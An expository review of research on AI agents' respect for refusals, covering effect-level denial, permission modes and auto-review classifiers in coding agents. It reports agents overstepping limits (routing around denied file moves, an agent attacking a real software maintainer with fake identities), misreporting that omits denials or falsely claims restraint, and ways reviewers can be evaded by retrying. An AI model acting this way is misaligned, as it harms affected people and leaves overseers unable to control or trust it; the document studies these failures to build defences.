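The result is mainly of historical interest. It was early evidence that a verbal refusal doesn't always bind an agent, but the agent was choosing from a short list of actions in a story. A second model narrated the consequences, and the researchers had set it to make them mostly bad. The agent used no real tools, and a model may well treat a fictional strike differently from a command on a live server. A rate of one in a thousand from a 2024 model in that setting can't be applied to current agents.

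### An incident on the open internet

In July 2026, agents went beyond their task while the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well seven models could break into a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped from anything, and it had switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. It had not specifically told the agents not to use the internet in this way, because it had not been clear that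 models with safety training needed that instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within its scope.

The missing instruction might have prevented the attack. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation for AISI with simulated tools. Mythos 5 resumed from a summary of its earlier work, to which the researchers had added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

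When asked directly, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. It could infer this from the facts but didn't apply it while working on the task. An explicit prohibition worked much better than the facts alone, though three failures in 25 is still a poor record for an action this serious.

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges, each with a stated target. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six models in 8% or fewer. GPT-5.5 never did, but it mostly cited practical obstacles when it held back, which suggests that restraint was not the main reason. Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 also mostly cited practical obstacles when they held back, while the other models mostly reasoned that the attack would be harmful or out of scope.

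Newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5 in these challenges, but they also suspected more often that they were being tested. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. Its attacks were still outside the stated scope, but it may act differently when it believes the consequences are real.

### When words are enough

Agents often obey stated limits. Whether they do may depend on how much the limit conflicts with the agent's goal, who issued it, how specific it is, and how long ago the agent read it. Researchers have tested some of these factors much more than others.

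**Conflict between the limit and the goal** probably matters a great deal. In CircumEval, an instruction to stop and report worked where a bare prohibition often failed. Similarly, when Xu and colleagues added an option to abandon the mission, it reduced catastrophic actions considerably but did not eliminate them. GPT-4o took the catastrophic action more often when they described the action as more effective or made events go worse, and less often when they made the consequences more severe. It had full authority in those runs, so they measure temptation more than disobedience. ScopeBench can't show how much the conflict contributes, because all its tasks involved such a conflict.

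Conflict can't fully explain the results either. Most agents obeyed the login notice, which ruled out the entire task, but most ignored the order to stop, which ruled out only the remainder. Munirathinam suggests that withdrawing is easier before the agent has done any work. The two tests also differed in wording and where the text appeared, so this explanation needs a separate experiment.

Only small tests have examined how **the source's authority** affects agents' behaviour. The owner's authorisation changed GPT-4o's behaviour but not that of GPT-4o-mini or Claude Code, with five runs or fewer each. Moving the stop order out of the command output made the OpenAI models notice it, but this changed both its position and its apparent source. A better test would keep the order's wording and position the same and attribute it in turn to the user, the server's owner and an unknown third party.

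**Specificity** has better support, mainly from replays of the AISI incident, where a direct prohibition succeeded far more often than a list of facts that implied it. The login notices also support it, since "withdraw" worked and "slow down" didn't. Formality seems less useful. Across the eight models in ScopeBench, violation rates for the formal and informal scope statements differed by no more than half a percentage point. Claude Opus 4.8 violated the informal version 11 points more often, but estimates for single models are imprecise because there were only 30 tasks.

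**Distance in the conversation** is the least tested. None of these studies varied how far a rule was from the point where the agent had a reason to break it. The nearest evidence comes from the replays, in which the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn. The summary at the start said that the maintainer was real, but the model became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the work went on. A rule might lose its effect in the same way, and it is gone entirely if the host shortens the conversation and leaves it out. Researchers could state the same rule 5, 50 and 500 steps before the agent has a reason to break it. They could also test whether repeating the rule just before a risky call restores its effect, which would be an easy fix for a host to make.

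## Making a refusal cover the result and not only the call

A rule stated in words can cover every route to an action but can't block any of them. Blocking one tool reliably stops that tool but leaves other routes open. Lian and colleagues propose that the host should apply each refusal to the effect of the blocked action, and keep it in force for the rest of the session.

### Effect-level denial

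They call this property effect-level denial. Let Dₜ be the set of effects the host has refused by step t of a session. Effect-level denial holds if, from then on, the host never executes a call that would produce any effect in Dₜ, whichever tool the agent uses.

In the budget example, suppose the agent's fourth call is to move_file and the host denies it. D₄ then contains one effect, that budget.xlsx ends up in board-papers. If the agent next calls copy_file with the same destination, the host must refuse that call too, even if no rule mentions copy_file. Reading the budget or leaving a note for Finance doesn't produce the effect, so those calls can go ahead.

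A host can make a refusal cover the result in two ways. An administrator can write the rule about the effect from the start, for example by refusing every write that would put a draft into board-papers. Or the host can keep its narrow rules, record each denied effect, and check later calls against that record. The record blocks nothing until the first denial, so if the agent starts with copy_file and no rule covers that tool, the host allows the copy.

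### A customer file and a vendor's folder

In the customer-list test, Lian and colleagues also compared a rule on one tool with a rule on the effect. They connected OpenAI's Agents SDK to the official MCP server for files and gave it a folder of invented customer records. The agent learned about the vendor's nightly collection from a note on the server, and company policy forbade putting customer data in the vendor's folder.

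The host blocked only move_file under the narrow rule, but blocked every tool that could write to the vendor's folder under the broad rule. In half the runs, the denial included a hint that write_file could create the file if move_file was unavailable. Three models had ten runs in each condition, and the researchers checked the disk to see where the file ended up.

GPT-4o-mini tried move_file first in every run and was denied. Without the hint, it stopped all ten times and told the user about the policy. With the hint, it got the file into the folder in nine of ten runs. All nine times it used copy_file, which was not named in the hint or the rule, and it never used write_file, the tool named in the hint. Blocking the tool named in the hint would therefore not have prevented any of these workarounds.

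The other two models often copied the file without trying move_file. The table combines the runs with and without the hint, giving 20 runs for each model under each rule.

| Model | Narrow rule: agent met the denial | Narrow rule: file reached the folder | Broad rule: agent tried to copy the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 20 | 9 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 5 | 15 | 12 |
| GPT-6-luna | 4 | 6 | 8 |

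Under the narrow rule, the file reached the vendor's folder in 30 of 60 runs. In 21 of those, the agent had never received a denial, so the copies weren't workarounds, but the vendor could still collect the file. A memory of denied effects would not have stopped these 21 copies. GPT-6-luna did better in ten other runs, where it read the note about the vendor and declined before trying to write anything.

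Under the broad rule, the file reached the folder in none of the 60 runs, although the agents tried to copy it in 30 of them. The protection came entirely from the rule's coverage. This was an easy case because the server offered a short, known list of tools and no shell.

When the researchers simulated a storage fault instead of a denial, the agents completed the task in 70 to 100 percent of runs. No policy applied in those runs, so they don't show whether the broad rule would have interfered with permitted work.

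### What the user hears

GPT-4o-mini left the denial out of its report after all nine workarounds, and in one reply it assured the user that the vendor could "pick it up tonight". The host's log would not have raised much suspicion, because it contained a denial followed by a call that the rules allowed.

The one false report of failure, from GPT-6-luna, is arguably worse, because the user would see no need to remove the file. The same model also wrote the best report in the test. After a denial with a hint, it named the policy and added, "I did not copy it by another method."

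What the user learns shouldn't depend on which of these reports the agent writes. The host issued the denial and could show it to the user directly, beside the agent's summary. The user would then at least see that the refusal conflicts with the claim of success. This would not help with the 21 direct copies, which were never denied.

### Comparing the defences

Lian and colleagues then tested defences on four models, using the simulated scenarios from their hint experiment. Every run began with a failed call and a hint in the failure message. The table gives the workaround rate in the 24 high-risk scenarios and the recovery rate in the 35 everyday ones. The last column shows how often the host refused a further call after the original denial.

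| Defence | Workarounds after a denial | Recoveries after a fault | Denial runs with a further refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 83% | – |
| Remove hints from all failures | 18% | 34% | – |
| Remove hints only from denials | 18% | 82% | – |
| Rule in the system prompt | 39% | 71% | – |
| Typed denial fields | 44% | 77% | – |
| Second model as guard | 7% | 9% | 58% |
| Memory of denied effects | 0% | 81% | 61% |
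| Memory, and hints removed from denials | 0% | 82% | 15% |

Removing hints from denials works well because the host knows whether it is returning a denial or a fault, even when the model can't tell. The remaining 18% is about the same as the workaround rate when models get no hint and find the other tool by themselves. Removing hints from faults as well prevents no more workarounds and eliminates most of the recoveries. But the defence covers only text that the host controls. If an outside service checks permissions itself and writes its own refusal, the host may not know that the message is a denial.

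**The prompt rule** told agents not to reach a denied result by another route. GPT-6-luna mostly obeyed, and its workaround rate fell from 72% to 17%, but GPT-4o-mini still bypassed 85% of denials. The rule also made agents less likely to try another route after technical faults, where it didn't apply. When the researchers added permission to recover from these faults, the recovery rate rose from 71% to 80%, but the workaround rate also rose, from 39% to 46%. The wording seems to have changed how readily the models switched tools overall more than how well they distinguished denials from faults.

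**Typed denial fields** put the decision, the denied effect and its scope into separate labelled parts of the message. The hint moved to a field called tool_suggestion, and the system prompt included a sentence stating that this field did not grant permission. That sentence alone lowered the workaround rate from 63% to 50%, while the fields without it lowered the rate only to 57%. GPT-4o-mini stayed at 96% in every version. The original denial had already named the host's policy as its source, so the new fields mostly repeated information the model already had, and the model could still follow the hint.

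The guard was a second model that read the whole conversation and allowed or blocked each call after the failure. Its instructions permitted the agent to switch tools after a fault, but it blocked 88% of the calls it reviewed after faults and 90% of those after denials. It had to infer the reason for the failure from the same text as the agent, and it apparently responded to the uncertainty by blocking nearly everything. The guard was GPT-4o-mini, which had also failed to distinguish denials from faults when it acted as the agent with a hint. A stronger guard might do much better, so this result is weak evidence about the reviewers in commercial products.

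The memory reduced occurrences of the denied effect to zero because the host refused every call that would produce it. Lian and colleagues acknowledge that this follows from the design, and say that the experiment measures the memory's drawbacks. They report that it refused no calls in 516 fault runs, but this also follows from the design, because those runs included no denials and the memory was therefore empty. An informative test would give the agent permitted work after a denial, such as moving a different file into a neighbouring folder, and count how often the memory wrongly blocked it.

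In the table, the memory gives the same protection whether or not the host removes the hints, but removing them still matters because it cuts the share of runs in which the memory is needed to stop a call from 61% to 15%. If a less reliable memory missed one forbidden call in five, and each of these agents tried only once, the forbidden effect would occur in about 12% of runs with the hints (a fifth of 61%) and 3% without them. Removing hints takes little work and doesn't depend on the host having any model of effects, so it is the obvious place to start.

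### Recognising the effect

The zero depends on the host recognising a call that would produce the denied effect. In the experiment, each scenario had exactly one alternative tool, so the check the researchers wrote for that scenario only had to detect whether the agent had called the tool with the relevant arguments. A host that offers a shell has to check a far larger set of possible calls.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ClawSentry*, built a memory of denied effects that works without advance knowledge of the scenario. Their system sits between the agent and its tools and reduces each call to a capability and a target, such as deleting a particular file. It then compares this description with the effects it has already denied. Ordinary code handles exact repeats and some clearly destructive effects, while uncertain matches between different tools go to a reviewing model that can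 read files but not change anything.

They tested the system on agents that had loaded malicious add-on packages, which is a different problem from an honest agent trying to finish a job. On a sample of 60 cases, attacks succeeded 12.7% of the time with the memory and 19.3% without it. The agent also completed its legitimate task less often with the memory (25.5% against 29.8%). Both differences amount to only three or four cases and could be chance. The 12.7% does not measure how often the memory missed something, because an attack can succeed without any earlier denial. Still, it is a more realistic indication than the zero of what such a memory might contribute.

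Shell commands are the hardest calls to classify, since one command can do many things and different commands can do the same thing. Claude Code already recognises some effects. According to Anthropic, it splits a compound command into parts and applies a deny rule if any part matches. When a command sends its output to a file, Claude Code checks that file against its file rules "as if Claude wrote or read that file directly". This file check applies to the effect, regardless of which program produced the output. Anthropic nevertheless calls rules that try to restrict a command's arguments "fragile", because the same request can be written in many ways.

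*CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses single commands in more depth. Its checker parses the command, classifies what the program does, works out which paths it would read or write, and looks for known dangerous patterns. It asks a language model only about unclear cases. On 220 dangerous and 329 safe commands, the checker caught 75.9% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flagged 0.9% of the safe ones, taking about two milliseconds per command. A language model on its own, judging every command, caught 67.3% and wrongly flagged 11.3%.

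Detection fell to 42.3% when the researchers switched off the analysis of what the program does, and to 52.7% when they switched off the analysis of paths. A memory of denied effects would need both kinds of information. But CARE checks whether a command is dangerous in general, and copying a spreadsheet isn't. It also evaluates each command without the conversation, so it can't take into account that the host has just refused to put this spreadsheet in that folder.

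A host could instead look up a description of what each command does to files. *Caruca* (Lamprou, Lazarek and colleagues, 2025) generates these descriptions automatically. A language model turns the command's manual into a formal list of options, and then software runs the command with many combinations of those options and records which files it touches. The resulting descriptions were correct for 59 of 60 commands. Testing takes considerable effort, with about 8.7 million combinations for the standard command that deletes files. The tests also normally cover at most four options at once and ignore environment settings. An agent can also write a new program, for which no description exists.

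### Checking below the tools

Even an unfamiliar program has to go through the operating system to open a file or contact another computer, so a check at that level doesn't depend on recognising the program. Davidovich and colleagues used restrictions of this kind in Boundary-Bench, and every process the agent started inherited them.

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) enforces more detailed rules inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. It attaches labels to data and passes them on as programs read and write. If a script copies the contents of a labelled customer file into a new file, the new file gets the label too, so a rule can keep labelled data out of the vendor's folder whatever the file is called. The system also explains each refusal to the agent, which ordinary operating-system errors do not. It slowed agents' work by 1.9% and a demanding software build by 8.4%.

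Operating-system checks reduce the problem of equivalence but don't remove it. Zheng and colleagues state that "semantically equivalent operations are not covered", so a rule that names one program won't catch another that does the same job, although the second program's file and network requests remain visible. *ClawLess* (2026), which translates policies into rules on requests to the operating system, notes that Linux has pairs of requests with almost identical functions, so whoever writes the rules has to list both.

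Coverage can also be split between two mechanisms. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and, when on, restricts shell commands and the processes they start. The built-in tools for reading and editing files run outside the sandbox and follow the permission rules instead. To block every route to a file, an administrator has to set both controls and keep them consistent.

A policy may also lack the detail needed to identify the effect it forbids. Zheng and colleagues examined the instruction files of 64 popular software projects and found 1,127 rules whose violation a program could in principle observe. Only 26.4% of these rules spelled out the commands and paths involved. The rest required knowledge of the project or the current task. For example, a kernel can't enforce "Never modify upstream source code" until someone identifies the folders that hold that code. Likewise,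 a host can't enforce "customer data may not be placed in this folder" against every tool without information about which files contain customer data.

### Showing that no route is left open

An administrator who has written a rule about an effect will want to know whether it really covers every route. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Holds the Pen?*, define the condition precisely. An action a is closed if, for every route π available to the agent:

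π has the same effect as a ⇒ the host checks π as if it were a, or denies π

They applied this test to a system that makes agents follow written specifications. They mapped the tools, subprocesses and file stores that the agent could reach, then ran 1,628 tests that tried to get past the checks, and found 11 open routes. None of the 220 tests that used the direct route succeeded, so testing only that route would have revealed no openings. The successful tests used less obvious routes, and included 4 of the 132 that started another process and 3 of the 264 that varied how a path was written.

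The researchers excluded the leaky parts from their guarantee. Only 110 of 250 mandatory requirements (44%) qualified for blocking in advance, even in a controlled environment whose contents the researchers knew. The share would probably be lower on an office computer with a browser and a dozen connected services. For the 110 that qualified, the guarantee still assumes that the map of routes is complete. It doesn't cover undeclared connections to the outside, faults in the checking software or effects that the system can't observe.

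For the other 140 requirements, the system lets the agent act in isolation, inspects the result and accepts it only if the requirement is met. This avoids having to predict what each call will do. In the budget example, the agent could work on a copy of the folders, and the host would check board-papers for unsigned drafts before applying the changes to the originals. This works for files because the host can hold back the changes, but it doesn't work for an email or a payment that has already been sent.

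Memory that lasts for only one session is not enough to enforce some policies. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, study rules that span several actions or sessions, such as limits on the purpose for which someone may use data. When nine language models judged each action separately, they approved the test violations almost every time, but they flagged the problem when they saw two executions side by side. To enforce such a rule, a monitor has to compare executions or accept false alarms. Keeping one file out of one folder is simpler, because the forbidden effect happens within a single session.

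A denial that covers the whole session can also remain in force after the reason for it is gone. Dₜ only grows, so if Finance approves the budget at noon, a host that follows the definition literally will keep refusing the move all afternoon. The host needs a way to remove an entry once its condition is met, and the agent must not be able to trigger the removal just by writing that Finance has agreed. ClawSentry accepts grants of extra authority only through channels reserved for its operators, so text in the conversation can't expand the agent's powers. The same restriction would make sense for lifting a denial.

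## Asking for permission and automatic reviewers

Someone with the right authority can often lift a denial. In the budget example, the agent can tell the user that the file needs Finance's approval and wait. Asking works less well when an agent has to do it dozens of times a day, so several companies now let a second model answer most requests for the user.

### Four ways to continue after a refusal

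Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, describe a permission system with a setting for what the agent should do after a refusal. Each permission pairs a resource with an action, such as reading the calendar for June 2026. The system refuses any call that the current permissions don't cover, and the agent then follows one of four modes:

- **Ask:** the agent tells the user which access it lacks and requests it.
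- **Skip:** the agent suggests a way to do the task without the forbidden resource, or asks the user how to proceed.
- **Infer:** a language model drafts the missing permission, and the user decides whether to grant it.
- **YOLO** ("you only live once"): a language model drafts and grants the permission without the user, and the agent retries until the call succeeds.

Sharma and Grossman consider Ask and Skip the most secure, if the user writes the permissions by hand. In Infer mode, an attacker could plant text that influences the draft, so the user has to read the draft carefully. They describe YOLO as "not secure at all" apart from its log, and recommend it only for experiments or for cases where checking the log afterwards is enough.

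An agent in Skip mode can look for alternatives fairly safely because each permission applies to a resource rather than to a single tool. If the agent may read June but not July, any other call that reads July needs the same missing permission. This protection depends on the application's developers correctly listing which resources each call uses, since the system can't check the list.

The same permissions work for agents that use a web browser. Before the agent sees a page, the system covers the forbidden parts with dark boxes marked with an X. In a demonstration with a tic-tac-toe website, an agent with no permissions saw a box over the history of past games. With permission to read, the agent saw the history, but boxes still covered the delete buttons. The agent can see from a box that something is there but off limits, as it can from a label on a disabled tool. But parts of a page that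 nobody has listed stay visible.

The demonstrations show that the checks work, but Sharma and Grossman triggered the refusals deliberately and did not measure how often agents follow each mode. The modes are instructions in the system prompt, so an agent in Ask mode could still look for a workaround.

Permissions stay in force until the user removes them. If a user grants write access to a calendar date so that the agent can move one meeting, the agent can later use that access to delete another meeting on that date. A permission that expired after one use would prevent this, but the agent would have to ask more often.

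### Approval fatigue

People who see many permission prompts tend to stop reading them, which developers call approval fatigue. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they do object when a question seems worth their attention.

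A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are harmless. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approves about 99% of the requests it receives. The steps people take to avoid prompts are more telling. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff allowed every command beginning with "python". Such a rule permits almost anything, since a Python program can delete files or send data just as a shell can. Too many prompts can therefore lead users to remove the enforced limits altogether.

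### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as an alternative to both constant prompts and no prompts. It is now the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code. Anthropic's *Permission modes* sets out how it handles a tool call:

1. Claude Code applies the deny, ask and allow rules that the user or an administrator has written. Auto mode suspends allow rules that are broad enough to permit any code, such as the one for "python".
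2. If no rule settles the matter, Claude Code approves actions that only read, and edits to files in the project folder. There are exceptions for some protected files.
3. A second model, the classifier, reviews almost everything else, including most shell commands and web requests.
4. If the classifier blocks the call, the agent receives the refusal as a tool result. It comes with a reason and an instruction to look for a safer path without trying to route around the block.
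5. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and a person gets the usual prompts.

Some runs have no person to ask. Under the March design, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached the cap. It now refuses the action and lets the agent keep working. This keeps one wrongly blocked action from ending the run, but the cap no longer limits how many refusals an unattended agent can accumulate.

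The classifier reads the user's messages, the project's instruction file and most of the agent's tool calls. It doesn't read the agent's explanations, because Anthropic doesn't want the agent to talk it into a bad decision. It doesn't read tool results either, since they may contain instructions from an attacker. When Anthropic included both, the classifier did worse on a test of overeager actions.

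For the budget file, this means the agent can't lift a denial by writing that Finance has agreed. But if Finance's real approval arrives in an email the agent opens, the classifier normally won't receive that email either, so the user has to pass on the approval.

A user's approval must be specific, so "You can force-push" doesn't clear a block on a forced push unless the user also names the branch. One approval normally covers one action, but if the user writes "don't push", Claude Code's classifier blocks every push until the user lifts the ban. The ban can disappear if Claude Code shortens the conversation and drops the message. No approval in the conversation can override Anthropic's hard denials, which by default cover sending private data outside the organisation.

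### How well the classifier works

All the figures in this part come from Anthropic's tests of its own product. In March, it ran the classifier on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees and on 52 overeager actions that agents had attempted in real sessions. The classifier blocked 0.4% of the ordinary calls and missed 17% of the overeager actions.

The classifier works in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check, which by itself blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the overeager ones. In the second, the classifier reasons step by step about whatever the first stage flagged, which clears most of the false alarms but also lets more dangerous actions through.

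A miss rate of 17% in 52 cases is about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the quick check, so the classifier may do worse on new ones. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes) has not agreed to a forced push.

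The August test compared the classifier with people. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused six that it had allowed. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

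This is good evidence that people miss dangerous commands mixed in with many routine ones, and that they get worse at catching them as the prompts accumulate. It is weaker evidence of how often developers miss them in their own work. The testers used an environment built for the study and had nothing to lose if a database was destroyed, so they may have been less careful than people protecting their own projects. They also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful, although they didn't know what the study was measuring.

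The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100%. Interpreting the 89% therefore requires the rate of false alarms, which Anthropic does not report for the testers. The commands were also clearly dangerous, while many of the overeager actions in the March test looked like reasonable steps towards what the user wanted.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety checks had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users had chosen the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

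The results are fairly strong evidence that auto mode is better than approving prompts by reflex or running without prompts, but not that it is better than careful review. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Codex and Cursor

OpenAI and Cursor both call their equivalent feature Auto-review. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a Codex agent that works inside a sandbox and asks permission when it needs to go beyond it, with a separate agent reviewing each request. Cursor's *Run Modes* describes a similar arrangement with a small, fast model as the reviewer.

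| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review | Cursor Auto-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer checks | Most calls that the rules don't settle, except reading and editing project files | Requests to go beyond the sandbox or to use tools that need approval | Calls that the user hasn't pre-approved and that can't run in the sandbox |
| What it reads | The user's messages, project instructions and tool calls | The user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and results | The user's current request, any custom instructions, and files it looks up |
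| What the agent is told after a refusal | The reason (often only the name of a rule), and to find a safer path without routing around the block | The reason, and not to pursue the same outcome another way. It may continue only with a "materially safer alternative", and must otherwise stop and ask | An explanation, which it can use to try another approach |
| When a person is asked | After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, or earlier if the agent asks | When the agent finds no safer alternative. Codex also ends the turn after three denials in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews | When the agent still thinks the action is right after a block |

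Codex's message is the most explicit of the three. It forbids the outcome as well as the call, which is close to what Lian and colleagues call effect-level denial, although Codex only states the ban on the outcome and doesn't enforce it. Codex also reports reviewer timeouts separately from denials, and tells the agent that a timeout doesn't prove the action is unsafe.

A user who disagrees with a denial in Codex can approve one retry of that exact action. The reviewer takes the approval into account but can still refuse.

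Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280, and the reviewer checked the other 720 and denied seven. After those denials, the agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. The reviewer also caught 90.3% of invented examples of overeager behaviour. This figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 17% miss rate, because Anthropic's cases came from real sessions.

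Cursor gives the agent more say after a block. If the agent still thinks the action makes sense, Cursor shows the user an approval prompt. Sending the disagreement to a person is sensible, but the agent whose judgement is in doubt decides whether to raise it. An insistent agent could also bring back the frequent prompts that the reviewer was meant to prevent. That doesn't seem to happen often so far. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak of Cursor report that the reviewer blocks around 4% of the actions it checks and that about 7% of chats contain at least one interruption.

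Gomes and McPeak also looked for cases in which the reviewer gave different answers to the same question, such as allowing an action six times and blocking it four times. If the reviewer is inconsistent, an agent may get a blocked call allowed by sending it again. They tightened the reviewer's instructions in response but don't report how often its answers still vary. Cursor's announcement of the feature, *Auto-review Run Mode*, calls it a "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary".

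Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to compare two of the products by testing agents against web pages and other content with planted instructions. None of 720 attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review. Most of that gap comes from the models, because without a reviewer the attack success rates were 0.09% for the Claude models and 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review therefore stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the results may be out of date.

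The most recent changes let people reserve certain decisions for themselves. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists documentation, added with a 5 November version of Codex, for command rules that require fresh approval from a person. Claude Code's ask rules do the same, and Cursor lets users describe in plain English which actions they want to approve. Claude Code's ask rules have the usual weakness of rules that match a command's text.

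### Continue another way, or stop?

All three products invite the agent to continue after a refusal, which makes sense because some refusals are mistakes. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a reviewer wrongly blocks an average of one in every 250 ordinary actions. If each mistake ended the run, long tasks would rarely finish. An agent that can look for another way usually needs only one extra attempt after a mistake.

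The agent may not know which other ways are legitimate. "Find a safer path" suggests that the goal is still achievable, though it is vaguer than the hints that led most of Lian and colleagues' models to bypass denials, because it doesn't name a tool. The word "safer" can also mislead. Suppose the classifier blocks move_file for the budget. Copying the file is arguably safer than moving it, because the original stays in drafts, but the copy still puts an unapproved draft in front of the board.

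Some refusals concern the method and others concern the outcome. Claude Code's classifier blocks a command that deletes a whole folder if it can't tell which folder the command refers to. The agent can then rerun the command with the exact path, which is what the rule is meant to achieve. Inviting the agent to try another way works well in that case. It works much less well for a ban on sending data outside the company, because every successful alternative would break the same rule.

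In one incident at Anthropic, an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to recover by publishing the report on a public code-sharing site, which would have disclosed it to anyone. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do.

In that case the reviewer caught the agent's mistake, and this is the main argument for letting agents continue: each new attempt can go through review. But an agent that keeps trying also gets more chances to slip past. If the reviewer misses 17% of bad actions and its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is:

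1 − 0.83ⁿ

If the reviewer's mistakes were independent, the chance of it wrongly approving at least one attempt would be 17% for one attempt, 43% for three and 84% for ten. The real risk should grow more slowly, because the reviewer will probably judge similar attempts similarly. But it still grows with repeated attempts, which is why a cap on refusals is useful and the agent's own restraint matters. Unattended runs probably need tighter fixed rules, since no one is there to take over when Claude Code reaches its cap.

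Many alternatives never reach the reviewer. Claude Code approves ordinary edits to project files without review, and Codex doesn't review actions the agent can already take inside its sandbox. In CircumEval, most of the successful workarounds went through unprotected parts of the project, so both systems might well have allowed them without review. The underlying problem, as Trębacz and colleagues write, is that an agent built to finish tasks is under pressure to treat a boundary as "just another obstacle to overcome".

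CircumEval also gives some support to Codex's wording, since only an instruction to stop and report eliminated workarounds in every model. Codex bans workarounds and tells the agent to stop and ask, but it first offers a safer alternative. Nobody has tested whether that offer weakens the ban or the instruction to stop. By contrast, Anthropic's auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions.

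None of the companies has published how often the agent's alternative produced the effect that the reviewer had just refused, a figure that would settle the matter. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of denials, but the user wouldn't necessarily accept an alternative that the reviewer accepts or never sees.

Until such figures exist, the host can choose its message based on which rule the agent broke. If the rule concerns the method, the host can invite another attempt. If it concerns the outcome, the host should instruct the agent to skip that step, continue with the rest of the task and report the denial. The reviewer can usually identify the rule it applied, so this would take little extra work. When it can't, asking a person is the better default, and with only seven denials in OpenAI's 10,000 actions, this would rarely interrupt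 anyone.

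## Testing whether an agent respects its limits

A tester can measure how often an agent gets around a refusal only if the test makes it possible to do so. The test also needs cases where the agent should carry on, because otherwise an agent that does nothing would pass.

### Building the test

For the budget file, a test could go like this:

1. The user asks the agent to put budget.xlsx into board-papers. The host denies move_file under a policy on unsigned drafts, but copy_file still works. The tester tries copy_file beforehand, since a temptation that leads nowhere would measure nothing.
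2. A matched case keeps the folders, tools and request but changes the reason for the failure. Now move_file reports a storage fault and no rule forbids the move, so copying the file is a good recovery.
3. The tester runs both versions many times, restoring the same starting state before each run.
4. A script checks whether the file ever reached board-papers.
5. A separate check compares the agent's final message with what happened.

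*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. In each pair, a single change to the request, the tools or the environment turns a task the agent should complete into one it should decline. An agent earns credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead pairs a person's approval with a rejection of the same action on the same shop records. The researchers checked the outcome in the records, so no model had to judge whether an order had been cancelled.

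A violation may not show in the final state. If the agent copies the budget into board-papers and deletes it a minute later, the folder looks untouched, but a board member may have opened the file. Deng and colleagues therefore count a denied effect even if the agent later reverses it. To detect such effects, the tester needs a log of changes as well as the final state.

The agent's report needs its own score because it can omit a refusal or falsely claim one. Liu and colleagues found that, in tasks agents should have declined, the agents held back without saying so in 17.8% of runs and acted but then claimed to have refrained in 2.6%. A tester who read only the messages would believe that false claim. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) warns that an evaluator who credits an accomplishment without examining the records rewards the report instead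 of the work.

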